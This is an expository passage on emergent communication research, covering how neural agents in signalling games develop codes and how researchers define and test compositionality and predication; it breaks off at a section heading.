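# How neural agents combine words for objects and words for properties in languages they invent

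## Signalling games between neural agents

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which researchers give two or more neural networks a task they can solve only by exchanging messages, then study the code that results. The available symbols have no meaning before training, and any meaning they acquire comes from their use in the task. The field grew quickly between 2016 and 2018, when researchers applied deep reinforcement learning to older questions about the origin of language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications in the field.

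Much of this work is about compositionality, the property of human languages by which the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Someone who knows "red square" and "green star" can understand "green square" the first time they hear it. Networks that invent their own code might build messages this way, with one part for the object and another for its property, or they might invent a separate name for every situation. Which they do depends on the game they play, how they learn, and how much of the result the experimenter has built in.

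### Lewis's game

The game comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who defended the idea that words have their meanings by convention in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, driving on the right works no better than driving on the left, but once everyone else drives on the right, nobody gains by switching.

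*Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) retells Lewis's example. The sexton of a Boston church watches for the British army and hangs one lantern if it is coming by land and two if by sea. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and prepares the defence accordingly. The sexton follows a sender's rule, which maps states of the world to signs, and Revere follows a receiver's rule, which maps signs to acts. The system would work equally well if both men took one lantern to mean sea and two to mean land.

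Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, analyses a signalling game with three states, three signals and three acts. Each state has one right act, and both players get a payoff of 1 for it and 0 for any other. They always succeed if the sender gives each state its own signal and the receiver answers each signal with the right act. There are six such codes, one for each way of matching the signals to the states. But the players can also get stuck with a partial code. For example, the sender may use one signal for both state 2 and state 3, and the receiver may answer it with act 3. If the states are equally likely, the players then succeed two times in three, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Skyrms reports that simple evolutionary dynamics end in such partial codes often enough to matter.

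Lewis's players were rational and knew a good deal about each other. Skyrms dropped both assumptions and showed that natural selection or trial and error can also produce signalling, which makes the game usable for neural networks.

### Two neural versions

In the neural versions, a network replaces each rule. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, showed two networks a pair of photographs of everyday things, such as cats, apples and cars, drawn from 463 concepts. The sender's input marked one photograph as the target, and the sender emitted one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver got the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and had to pick the target. A game in which the receiver picks the sender's target from a set of candidates is called a referential game.

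The pairs won 99 to 100 per cent of their test games, but one type of sender used only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things. Two symbols were enough because there were only two candidates to choose from, and the sender got no extra reward for naming the concept.

Havrylov and Titov (2017) made the task harder in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. The sender saw only the target, the receiver had to find it among 127 distractors, and messages could be up to 14 symbols long. A message needs more than one symbol to have separate parts for an object and its properties.

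In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the sender's input from the message. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) uses this form because codes in referential games depend on the number and choice of distractors. If the candidates in a referential game never differ in colour, the agents can win every round with messages that omit it. In a reconstruction game, omitting colour lowers the receiver's accuracy whenever colour varies.

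### One round, from input to loss

Most studies of word combination use only an attribute-value world. The experimenter lists the possible values of a few attributes, such as colour and shape, and each object has one value from each list. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) tabulates 34 studies, of which 18 use only inputs of this kind, 11 use only raw inputs such as images, and 5 use both.

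A simple game might use three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, star). The usual coding is one-hot, which represents each value as a row of zeros with a single 1 at that value's place in its list. Blue is 0 0 1, square is 0 1 0, and a blue square is the two rows joined, 0 0 1 0 1 0. The shape stands in for the object and the colour for its property, although the coding treats the two lists alike. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024), an introduction for newcomers, describes a round as follows.

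1. The program draws a blue square and feeds the six numbers to the sender, which turns them into an internal vector.
2. From that vector the sender computes a probability for every symbol in the vocabulary, and the program samples one. The sender takes this symbol back in and computes new probabilities for the next, until the message reaches its maximum length or an end marker comes up.
3. The receiver, usually a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory), takes in the symbols and ends with a vector for the whole message.
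4. In a reconstruction game the receiver now gives a probability to each colour and each shape. In a referential game it compares the message vector with a vector for each candidate, and turns the degrees of match into probabilities.
5. The program computes the loss, the number that training is meant to lower. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to the right answer.

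If the receiver gives blue a probability of 0.5 and square 0.25, the reconstruction loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or about 2.08. The loss is zero if the receiver gives both correct properties a probability of 1. In a referential game with four candidates, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. After each batch of rounds, the program adjusts the weights of both networks slightly and runs another batch. Lazaridou and colleagues made 50,000 such adjustments.

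The design has changed little since then. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses a referential game with attribute vectors, one-hot symbols and small recurrent networks, and calls this set-up about as "vanilla" as any in the literature. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) uses the reconstruction game, in which a round on state s succeeds when g(f(s)) = s, where f is the sender and g is the receiver.

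### Why discrete symbols block ordinary training

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires every step between weight and loss to be smooth, but picking a symbol is not. Suppose the sender scores symbol *a* at 2.0 and symbol *b* at 1.5, and sends the one with the higher score. After a small change in the weights, the sender still picks *a*, so the receiver gets the same input, the loss doesn't change, and the gradient is zero. At the point where *b* overtakes *a*, the output jumps and the gradient does not exist. Sampling the symbol similarly prevents the gradient from passing through. The receiver can still learn from its own errors, but no gradient from those errors reaches the sender.

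REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule from 1992, needs no path through the message. The sender samples a message m for an input x, the round yields a reward R, and the program moves the sender's weights in the direction

(R − B) · ∇ log p(m | x),

where B is a baseline such as the average recent reward. Messages that did better than average become more likely and the rest less likely. The rule is right on average but noisy, because one number has to serve for the whole message and the sender can try only a tiny share of the possible ones. With a vocabulary of V symbols and messages of length L there are V^L messages. Havrylov and Titov had 10,000 symbols, which at length 14 makes 10^56.

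The straight-through Gumbel-softmax builds a substitute path. It rests on a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The program adds random noise g_k, of a type known as Gumbel noise, to the log-probability of each symbol k and picks the highest total, which amounts to a fair draw from the sender's probabilities. The receiver gets that one discrete symbol. When the program computes gradients, though, it treats the symbol as a smooth mixture in which symbol k has the weight

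exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_i exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ),

and through this mixture the receiver's error can flow back to the sender. The gradient is therefore only approximate. The temperature τ sets how soft the mixture is, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes the trade-off: a smaller τ gives less bias and more variance.

Havrylov and Titov compared REINFORCE with the Gumbel method. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and performed better only when messages were one symbol long. After the first 400 updates, the Gumbel method's approximate gradient was less than 90 degrees from the true one over 99 per cent of the time, so the bias did little harm in their game. Rita and colleagues object that the sender receives the receiver's exact error, as if the two were mentally connected, which is impossible for animals or people. This objection is fair for a model of evolution but matters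 less when studying what codes networks can arrive at. Bailey and colleagues find no clear evidence that either method is better at producing compositional codes. In their table, 16 studies use the Gumbel method, 11 use REINFORCE and 4 use a hybrid.

### Why the agents start without a language

Some researchers now have large language models play these games, and *GlossoGen* (2026) mentions a recent line of such work. But these models have already been trained on an enormous amount of text in which adjectives combine freely with nouns. If two of them settled on "blim tok" for a blue square and "blim rus" for a blue star, the reuse of "blim" might simply carry over from English. Bailey and colleagues accept that language models are useful for studying how a language changes through use and across generations. To find out what makes compositional behaviour arise in the first place, they recommend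 agents with no pretraining, since any structure in the code must then come from the task, the training or the network's architecture.

The agents are small as a result. According to the same survey, most of the interesting recent results come from models with fewer than 6 million parameters, which run on an ordinary desktop computer. Whether the findings carry over to large networks is largely untested.

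Agents that start without a language can also still have prior knowledge. Lazaridou and colleagues passed their photographs through a vision network that had already learned to sort images into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named. In an attribute-value world, the experimenter goes further and separates colour from shape before the sender computes anything. Such a study can't show how agents discover attributes, only how they find words for them.

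### Nine labels or six words

The three colours and three shapes make nine objects. The table gives two codes for them. One labels the objects 1 to 9, and the other uses the letters *a*, *b*, *c* for the colours and *d*, *e*, *f* for the shapes.

| | circle | square | star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **red** | 1 or *a d* | 2 or *a e* | 3 or *a f* |
| **green** | 4 or *b d* | 5 or *b e* | 6 or *b f* |
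| **blue** | 7 or *c d* | 8 or *c e* | 9 or *c f* |

With one-symbol messages, the sender needs nine symbols. With two-symbol messages, it can use six, because three colour words and three shape words form nine pairs. Three symbols would be enough if position alone showed whether a symbol stood for a colour or a shape. The difference grows quickly as properties or values are added. The game in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) has four values each for colour, shape and style, so 12 words can describe 64 objects. With two properties of 100 values each, the largest number of values per property in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, 200 words could describe 10,000 objects.

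Reusable words also work for new combinations. If no blue star came up in training, a receiver that had learned the letter code could still work out what *c f* meant from the other messages, but one that had learned the numeral code could not interpret 9.

None of this gives the networks a reason to use separate words for colour and shape, though. A sender with six symbols and two places has 36 possible messages for nine objects. Any code that gives each object a different message earns the full reward, provided the receiver learns it. There are 36 × 35 × … × 28 such codes, about 34 trillion, and only 1,440 of them use six words, one for each colour and shape, in a fixed order. Training does not make every code equally likely, so this ratio is not the probability of getting a compositional one, but it does mean that a perfect score is little evidence of which kind of code the networks use.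 Rita and colleagues report that compositional codes do not arise spontaneously in simple referential games, even when the objects are already divided into attributes.

The symbols in a longer message need not have separate meanings. Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine randomly reassigning the binary numerals to numbers. The numerals would still share parts, and the order of the parts would still matter, but no rule would lead from the parts to the number. The same can be done to the letter code by shuffling the nine two-letter messages among the nine objects. A receiver with enough capacity can memorise the new code and win every round, even though *a* no longer stands for red. Each pair of letters is now a holistic message, a label for the whole situation.

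Skyrms describes a game in which each signal in a successful code must carry the same information whatever signal accompanies it. There are four states and two senders, each with a partial view. The first sender sees only whether the state is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4, and signals red or green. The second sees only whether it is one of 1 and 3 or one of 2 and 4, and signals blue or yellow. The receiver combines the two signals to pick one of four acts. Red carries the same information beside blue as beside yellow because its sender cannot see the distinction that the second sender signals. A neural sender has access to both colour and shape, so each of its symbols can depend on both. For its two-part message about a blue square to mean what its parts mean, the part for blue must at least also signal blue when the shape is a star.

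## What counts as saying that an object has a property

A message with one word for blue and another for square is compositional, but it may not assert that a square is blue. It might only list two features or pick out one square among several. Baroni (2020), in *Rat big, cat eaten! Ideas for a useful deep-agent protolanguage*, gives a starting definition of predication as a speaker asserting a property of an object. The examples include "rat big", "child hungry", "sister running" and "apple eaten". Baroni uses "property" broadly, for actions and states as well as features, so it doesn't matter whether English would use an adjective or a verb. Even the warning "A rat!" counts, as a short form of "rat near".

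### A language for household robots

A protolanguage is a simple language with only a few constructions. Most linguists think our species went through such a stage, and children go through one when they start putting two words together. Baroni asks which protolanguage would make neural agents useful soonest, and imagines specialised household robots that check the refrigerator, watch for boiling water and look for a lost phone. Programmers could not write the robots' messages in advance, because the owners keep buying new cereals and gadgets, and the meaning of a word can depend on the thing it describes. For example, "full" means something different for a dishwasher than for a pot.

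Categorisation is one of three priorities that Baroni draws from this scenario. No two sightings of an apple look quite the same, so the agents have to sort noisy input into classes. The classes should not be so narrow that every sighting gets its own word, or so broad that everything is an "entity". Baroni complained that few researchers studied this, because most toy inputs were already sorted.

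Agents also need a way to coin words for new things. They could start with some 20,000 symbols and take an unused one for each new thing. Baroni prefers to give them a small alphabet, so that they have to build words out of meaningless units, as people do with speech sounds. This should come before combining words, partly because combinations are of little use until a language has a good stock of words, and partly because an observer who doesn't know how the agents name simple things can't tell whether "baama" is two words for a red triangle or one.

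The remaining priority is to combine words for arguments, the things that messages are about, with words for predicates. Baroni wants the agents to discover the properties themselves, for instance by noticing what red hair and red tomatoes have in common, instead of reading "red" off a list. Programmers should design games in which agents do better if they develop these abilities, and should not build the abilities in.

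### What context has to supply

A language this small is often ambiguous. "Rat big" could mean that rats are big in general or that there is one big rat in the kitchen. "Apple eaten" doesn't specify whether it refers to a particular apple. "Sister running" could be a statement, a question or an order. Baroni expects context to resolve these ambiguities, because the first talking agents will do a few familiar tasks in a few familiar places. He thinks the language can do without ways to express abstract ideas, hypotheticals and degrees of belief at first.

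Baroni also treats pronouns and names as ordinary nouns, as in "me hungry" and "Marco hungry", and quantities as ordinary properties, as in "rat many". The agents would describe an event with two participants by placing two predications side by side.

"Rat many" only loosely fits the definition, because "many" describes the group rather than any single rat. A receiver that applied it to each rat, as it would apply "hungry", would misinterpret the message. "Me hungry" fits better, but researchers have hardly studied such messages. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) notes that work on invented codes has concentrated on references to the outside world, with very little on whether agents develop ways to refer to themselves.

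Baroni's claim that most useful messages highlight a property of an object is plausible, but it rests on examples and on how much children can do with two words, without a count of what household robots would need to say.

### The pantry and the shopping agent

Baroni also sketches a game that might produce such a language. A pantry agent keeps track of household supplies, which change as people eat some items and others go bad. A shopping agent has to replace whatever is missing, possibly on a budget. The agents would see natural photographs of household goods, some appearing often and many others rarely. Many items would differ in only one feature, such as sweets of different colours, and software could distort the pictures to imitate rotting. Baroni hopes for messages like "tomatoes green", "potatoes out" and "mozzarella rotten", but calls the sketch "rather hand-wavy".

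The rules would need to be stricter to produce all three messages. The shopper should buy mozzarella whether the mozzarella in the pantry is rotten or someone has eaten it. A pantry agent could send the same message in both cases without doing worse at the game, so it has no reason to have a word for "rotten". It would have a reason if the shopper also had to throw the rotten cheese away.

A colour word can help to identify an object without reporting anything about it. If the household has run out of red sweets but has plenty of green ones, "sweets red" tells the shopper which sweets to buy. "Tomatoes green" is ambiguous because it could be a report that the tomatoes in the pantry are unripe or an order for green tomatoes.

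### "The big rat" and "the rat is big"

Linguists call the identifying use modification. Suppose there are two rats in the kitchen and someone says "the big rat". The listener can see the size of both, and learns which one the speaker means. If there is only one rat and only the speaker can see it, "the rat is big" tells the listener something new about an animal they already know of. Unlike "the big rat" on its own, this sentence can be true or false. A speaker could use a list such as "red, triangle" for either purpose, but the list itself doesn't indicate which.

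The same predicate can be used to identify an object or to state the main point about it. Dessalles (2017), in *Language: The missing selection pressure*, discusses a sentence whose main point is that Lucy is a chess champion. If the listener doesn't know Lucy, the speaker can describe her as somebody's sister and, if necessary, identify that person by mentioning a meeting. "Sister", "meet" and "champion" are all predicates, but the first two only help the listener work out who Lucy is.

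English marks the difference between attribution, as in "big rat", and predication with the verb "is" and with word order. Other languages may not mark it. Gil (2024) describes the Riau dialect of Indonesian as having no grammatical distinction between the two. In a lecture, Gil writes the meaning of one two-word expression as A(BICYCLE, THATAWAY), where A means only that bicycle and thataway are associated in some way. If that analysis is right, the lack of a marker in a neural code would not show that its users never predicate. Evidence of predication has to come from what the receiver has before the message and what the message adds.

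The two standard games do badly on this test:

| | What the receiver has beforehand | What the message adds | Closest English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Referential game** | all the candidates, with their colours and shapes | which one is the target | "the blue square" |
| **Reconstruction game** | no particular object | the colour and shape of one | "there is a blue square" |
| **Predication** | an object it can already identify | a property of that object | "the square is blue" |

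It is also unclear whether messages in these games assert anything. One lantern in the Boston church could mean "the British are coming by land" or "prepare to meet them on land", and Revere would do the same thing either way. The difference would show only if the right response depended on something else that the receiver knew. For example, "cat hungry" is more than an order to open a tin if the receiver responds by going shopping when there are no tins left.

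### Why colour and shape are interchangeable

In logic, as Hurford explains in *Proto-Propositions*, a proposition consists of a predicate, which gives a property or relation, and one or more arguments, which refer to individual things. Hurford (2003) points out in *The Neural Basis of Predicate-Argument Structure* that common nouns, adjectives and verbs all correspond to predicates. "There is a crouching lion" therefore becomes Lion(x) ∧ Crouch(x), where ∧ means "and". The argument x refers to the animal, and "lion" gives a property of it, just as "crouching" does.

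The formula for a red triangle in a colour-shape game is Red(x) ∧ Triangle(x). It means the same as Triangle(x) ∧ Red(x), so nothing in the formula makes the triangle the object and red its property. The experimenter chooses to treat the shape as the object.

The agents' score can't break the tie either. Take the game with three colours and three shapes, and write each object as a pair (i, j), with i for the colour and j for the shape. Let σ swap the two numbers, so that σ(i, j) = (j, i). Suppose a sender f and a receiver g have a perfect code, so that g(f(s)) = s for all nine objects. Now make a new sender that applies σ before f, and a new receiver that applies σ after g. For any object s the result is

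σ(g(f(σ(s)))) = σ(σ(s)) = s.

The new pair also has a perfect score and uses the same nine messages, but the colour words now mean shapes and the shape words now mean colours. With ten shapes and three colours, an exact swap is impossible, but the two lists of words differ only in length.

A fixed word order would not show that a message says an object has a property, because the order may come from how the designers coded the inputs. In an experiment without communicating agents, Levy and Kirby (2006), in *Evolving Distributed Representations for Language with Self-Organizing Maps*, had a network match two-letter strings to nine meanings, each made of one of three predicates and one of three arguments. In seven of eight runs the network gave each predicate and each argument a consistent letter, and in all seven the argument's letter came first. But in the vectors that coded the meanings,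 two meanings with the same argument had a similarity of about 0.7, while two with the same predicate had a similarity of about 0.3. Levy and Kirby did not test whether this difference caused the order.

Some evidence also comes from a simulation in which the meanings were symmetric. Hurford reports that the agents in John Batali's 2002 simulation started with conjunctions of one-place predicates and developed nothing like a distinction between nouns and verbs. That fits the argument above, although a single simulation could have failed to produce the distinction for other reasons.

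Baroni's own example is an exception to the symmetry. As Hurford notes, a big flea is not big. "Big" means big for a flea, or big for a rat, so the noun sets the standard for the adjective, and Rat(x) ∧ Big(x) leaves this out. In a game where sizes varied by species, words for animals and words for sizes would not be interchangeable. But the noun sets the standard in both "the big rat" and "the rat is big", so this asymmetry distinguishes nouns from adjectives but not modification from predication.

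### A game in which the difference would show

Predication proper requires a game in which both agents have already identified the object. Hurford's example is "This is hot!", which works because speaker and listener attend to the same thing. The sender must also know a property of the object that the receiver doesn't, and the property must change while the object stays the same.

In a hypothetical game, a rat, a cat and a dog live in a kitchen. Each is always hungry, asleep or wet. Both agents can tell the animals apart and follow them from round to round, but only the sender can see their states. Whenever an animal's state changes, the sender sends a message. The receiver has to feed the hungry animals, dry the wet ones and leave the sleeping ones alone.

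The kitchen can be in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conditions, since each of the three animals has one of three states. A message changes the receiver's information about one animal, replacing its old state and leaving the other animals as they were. If "rat asleep" follows "rat hungry", the rat is now asleep and no longer hungry. If "cat hungry" follows "rat hungry", both animals need food. Animals and states can't be swapped as colours and shapes could, because all three animals can be hungry at once, and the swap would turn this into one animal in three states, which the rules forbid.

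The game stops testing predication if any of its conditions is missing:

- If the receiver could not identify the animals beforehand, each message would have to introduce one, as in a reconstruction game.
- If the receiver could see the animals' states, a message could only point to one of them.
- If the rat were always hungry, "rat" would be enough, and "hungry" would add nothing.

There must also be several animals that the message could be about. If both agents knew it was about the rat, the sender would need only the word "hungry". That would still be a predication, but the argument would come from context, so there would be no combination of words to study.

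As in the colour-shape game, the agents could succeed just as well with nine unanalysed labels, so success would not prove that they had reusable words. An experiment on predication has to check both what agents use a message to do and whether the message has parts, because they can use a holistic message to assert that the rat is hungry or a compositional one only to list features.

Standard inputs would also need something to stand for x. The row of zeros and ones for a blue square has places for blue and for square, but none for the thing that is blue and square. Hurford suggests that the visual system provides this in humans and many other animals. One pathway in the brain picks out and tracks up to about four objects without classifying them, and another assigns properties to them. In *Predicates*, a commentary on the 2003 article, Arbib objects that such predicates are an outside description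 of what the brain does, which the brain itself can't use. The dispute matters less for neural agents, because a designer can give the network a separate slot for each object.

Bosc and Vincent (2022), in *The Emergence of Argument Structure in Artificial Languages*, consider a game in which the receiver sees only some features of an object and the sender supplies the rest. They reject it as unrealistic because people usually see shape and colour together and rarely need to ask about either. A missing feature matters mostly as a clue to what the object is. For example, something white and round is probably a plate, and once we know that, its exact look is unimportant. This is a good objection to hiding the colour of a square, but it is much weaker for states such as hungry, rotten or empty, which change over time and which people ask about every day. A shopper may know that there is mozzarella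 in the refrigerator and still need to know whether it has gone off.

### Predicates that relate several things

Bosc and Vincent use "predicate" in a different sense, to mean expressing that a relation holds between several entities, as in "the blue triangle is above the red circle". By that standard, "rat big" is not a predication, and the earlier games produced only artificial noun phrases such as "blue triangle". In their experiment, both agents see the relation and the sender has to describe the participants that the receiver can't see, so Bosc and Vincent expect no equivalent of a verb in the messages. In Baroni's "rat big", by contrast, the word for the predicate is usually the most important part.

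Both usages are legitimate in logic, where a predicate can take one argument or several. The difference matters when comparing results, because success at one task is little evidence of success at the other. Researchers had already disagreed about which kind of predicate is more basic. Hurford proposes that before language all mental predicates took a single argument, while Dominey, in *Representational Limitations of the One-place Predicate*, considers such predicates too limited a basis for representing situations. Baroni starts with one argument for the practical reason that a single predication is hard enough.

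### Is compositionality the right target?

LaCroix (2019) argues in *Biology and Compositionality* that researchers should not be aiming at compositionality. If language evolved gradually, related species should have simpler forms of composition. But LaCroix finds most of the evidence for meaningful call combinations in a few African forest monkeys of the genus *Cercopithecus*, and nothing similar in other monkeys or in great apes.

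Apes and these monkeys last shared an ancestor about 25 million years ago. If that ancestor could combine calls, almost all its descendants must have lost the ability. It must then have stayed unchanged for over 20 million years in the few monkeys that kept it, while in the human line it grew into full language within the last 2 million years or so. LaCroix considers this too unlikely and concludes that compositionality had no precursor in nature. If so, a gradual account of language has to start from something else.

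LaCroix's alternative is reflexivity, which *Summary of Dissertation* (2019) defines as the ability to use language to talk about language. LaCroix proposes that agents use signals they have already learned to shape the signals they learn next, and that this feedback gradually makes the system more complex. LaCroix defends the same alternative in *Reflexivity, Functional Reference, and Modularity* (2022).

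The evolutionary argument depends heavily on the evidence about apes available in 2019. One well-documented case of apes combining calls in the wild would undermine it. Gil's lecture lists two-sign sequences from captive apes, such as "hide peanut" and "water hide", but these apes were using symbols that people had given them, so the sequences show that apes can pair signs but not that they do so in the wild.

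The step from biology to machine learning is even weaker. LaCroix cites networks that learned "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" but then failed on "jump twice", and suggests they failed because compositionality is the wrong target. But those networks were learning to follow instructions in a language the experimenters had written, and the training data or the architecture could also explain their failure.

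Baroni could reply that the 2020 proposal is about what would make a protolanguage useful, and he says in a footnote that researchers interested in the origins of human language may have other priorities. A robot that can report a new combination of object and property is useful whether or not any monkey could do the same. This reply does not cover the whole proposal, though, because Baroni also appeals to evolution when arguing that agents should coin words before they combine them. Without that appeal, the case for coining words first would have to rest on the practical argument about telling one word from two.

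Reflexivity would not replace predication. Agents that used old signals to establish new ones would still need a way to tell each other that the mozzarella was rotten. Compositionality also remains a standard goal. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes the codes of trained agents as often non-compositional, and lists structured inputs and pressure for codes to be easy to learn among the conditions that make composition more reliable.

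## How two symbols can carry an object and a property

In a hypothetical world, there are three objects, a rat, a cat and an apple, and each can be big, eaten or near. That makes nine situations, and the sender has to report each one in two symbols. All five codes in the table can do this.

| | **A:** separate words, fixed order | **B:** shared symbols, fixed order | **C:** separate words, free order | **D:** entangled | **E:** arbitrary labels |
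| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **rat big** | k x | 0 0 | k x or x k | 0 0 | 1 2 |
| **rat eaten** | k y | 0 1 | k y or y k | 2 1 | 0 2 |
| **rat near** | k z | 0 2 | k z or z k | 1 2 | 1 0 |
| **cat big** | n x | 1 0 | n x or x n | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| **cat eaten** | n y | 1 1 | n y or y n | 0 2 | 2 1 |
| **cat near** | n z | 1 2 | n z or z n | 2 0 | 1 1 |
| **apple big** | t x | 2 0 | t x or x t | 2 2 | 2 0 |
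| **apple eaten** | t y | 2 1 | t y or y t | 1 0 | 2 2 |
| **apple near** | t z | 2 2 | t z or z t | 0 1 | 0 1 |

A and C have the same six words, but C lets the sender put them in either order. B makes do with three symbols, and their position shows whether they stand for objects or properties. D also has three symbols, but the sender has to calculate them. Number the rat, cat and apple 0, 1 and 2, and do the same for big, eaten and near. Then

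first symbol = (object − property) mod 3,
second symbol = (object + property) mod 3,

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3, so that 3 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 2. E deals out the nine pairs of digits at random.

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) introduced the entangled code in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* to show that a code without separate words can suit some tasks as well as one with them.

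### Decoding "apple eaten"

In A the message is *t y*. The receiver needs a dictionary with six entries, in which *t* means apple and *y* means eaten. The order adds no information, because no word for an object is also a word for a property.

In B the message is *2 1*. The dictionary again has six entries, but each includes a position, so 2 in first place means apple and 1 in second place means eaten. A receiver that read the message backwards would decode it as "cat near". Similarly, in the English phrase "orange orange", an example from Bailey and colleagues, only position distinguishes the colour from the fruit.

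In C, the message is *t y* or *y t*. The six entries of A are enough if the receiver treats both orders alike.

In D the message is *1 0*. The 1 in first place leaves three possibilities: rat near, cat big and apple eaten. These include every object and every property, so the 1 alone doesn't narrow down either. The 0 in second place leaves rat big, cat near and apple eaten, so the two symbols together can only mean "apple eaten".

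The receiver can also recover the object and the property by arithmetic. Adding the two symbols cancels the property and leaves twice the object's number. Here the sum is 1, and the only number from 0 to 2 whose double leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 is 2, the apple. Subtracting the first symbol from the second leaves twice the property's number. This gives −1, which has remainder 2, so the property is number 1, eaten. The method needs an odd number of values. With two objects and two properties, for example, "rat big" and "cat eaten" would both be sent as *0 0*.

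In E the message is *2 2*, and the receiver has to look it up in a list of nine messages. Knowing that *2 1* means "cat eaten" and *2 0* means "apple big" doesn't help the receiver interpret *2 2*.

B, D and E use the same nine strings. The string *1 0* means "cat big" in B, "apple eaten" in D and "rat near" in E, so someone who saw only the messages, and not the situations that go with them, could not tell the codes apart.

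The codes differ more in larger worlds. Kharitonov and Baroni used two attributes with 31 values each, giving 961 combinations. A receiver would need 62 dictionary entries for A, B or C, 62 numbers and two formulas for D, and 961 labels for E. A receiver that had worked out D's arithmetic could also decode new combinations, as it could with separate words.

### Why Frege's principle lets all five through

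The usual definition of compositionality goes by the name of the German logician Gottlob Frege. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. The logician Richard Montague put this as an equation. If F is a rule that joins two expressions a and b, and m gives the meaning of an expression, there must be a way G of combining meanings such that

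m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

A easily satisfies the equation, since m(*t*) is apple, m(*y*) is eaten, and G attaches the property to the object. D also satisfies it, with 1 in first place meaning "object minus property is 1", 0 in second place meaning "object plus property is 0", and G requiring both to be true.

Even E satisfies it if symbols can have odd enough meanings. For example, 2 in first place could mean a table that gives "apple big" if 0 follows, "cat eaten" if 1 follows and "apple eaten" if 2 follows. G then looks up the second symbol in the table.

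This problem is general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zadrozny proved in 1994 that any assignment of meanings to strings can be replaced by a compositional one from which the old meanings can be recovered. Janssen showed in 1983 that changing the rules of syntax can have the same effect. The principle of compositionality therefore excludes almost nothing without limits on which meanings and rules are allowed.

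Kharitonov and Baroni call the standard definition "so general as to be vacuous" for their purposes, because it would count D as compositional. They replace it with naïve compositionality, which requires each symbol to refer to exactly one input element (here, one of the three objects or three properties), whatever other symbols it appears with.

A and C pass. D fails because a 1 in first place appears with every object and every property, and E fails because its symbols have no stable meaning. B passes only because Kharitonov and Baroni leave open what counts as a symbol. A symbol can be a character, a character in a certain position, or a string of characters, so a 2 in first place and a 2 in second place can count as different symbols in B.

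The symbols of a word need not be adjacent. Baroni mentions codes that interleave the symbols of two words, which would turn "rat" and "big" into "rbaitg". Such a code could be perfectly compositional but hard for people to read.

The definition also has a loophole. Suppose a sender had three words for "rat", one for use with "big", one with "eaten" and one with "near", and did the same for everything else. Each word would arguably refer to one element, but no word would appear in two messages. Kharitonov and Baroni's informal description rules this out by requiring that users can freely combine the symbols, including in ways they have never seen.

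### Compositional with respect to what?

Whether a code is naïvely compositional depends on which elements are listed. If the list consisted of the sums and differences in D's formulas, D would pass and B would fail. In a geometrical example from Kharitonov and Baroni, one code gives a point's two coordinates and another gives its coordinates on axes turned by 45 degrees. Each symbol in the second code depends on both original coordinates, but the code would look orderly to someone who used the turned axes. Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues, whom Bailey and colleagues quote, conclude that compositionality "should be defined together with features".

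In the world of rats and apples, D's features group things like a near rat, a big cat and an eaten apple, which have nothing in common except a number that depends on the order in which somebody listed them. "Eaten", by contrast, is a property that eaten apples and eaten cats share, and that a receiver might need to act on. This is a reason to prefer B, but it depends on the world and the task, so we couldn't find it by inspecting the code alone.

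### "Red triangle", "biggest apple" and "not red"

Words with stable meanings can still be combined in more than one way. In *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (2020), Steinert-Threlkeld calls a system trivially compositional if its users always interpret a complex expression by intersecting the meanings of its parts. For example, "red triangle" picks out whatever is in both the set of red things and the set of triangles.

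To find the "biggest apple", the receiver has to start with the apples and compare them with each other. Intersecting the set of apples with the set containing the biggest thing can fail. If a kitchen contains three apples, 6, 7 and 8 centimetres wide, and a larger melon, the biggest thing is the melon, so the intersection is empty. "Biggest" works as an instruction for what to do with the set that the other word supplies.

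"Not red" is similar. The receiver has to take everything outside the set of red things, because there is no set of "not" things to intersect with it. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) build a small code on this idea. It has a word for "box" but none for "circle", so its sender describes circles as "not box". They call a code non-trivially compositional when the meaning of the whole is a more complex function of the parts than an intersection.

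Even a simple language can have such a function. Steinert-Threlkeld cites an analysis of Campbell's monkeys, which have an alarm call for eagles, *hok*, and a general one, *krak*. Adding *-oo* to either makes the alarm less severe. On this analysis, *-oo* has no message of its own and only modifies the call it is attached to.

Linguists disagree about how much of human language needs more than intersection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Pietroski, who explains combination by a largely uniform rule of conjunction, with David Lewis, who favoured a rule that applies one part, as a function, to the rest. The word "biggest" fits Lewis's rule more obviously than Pietroski's.

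### Which of Baroni's examples are conjunctions

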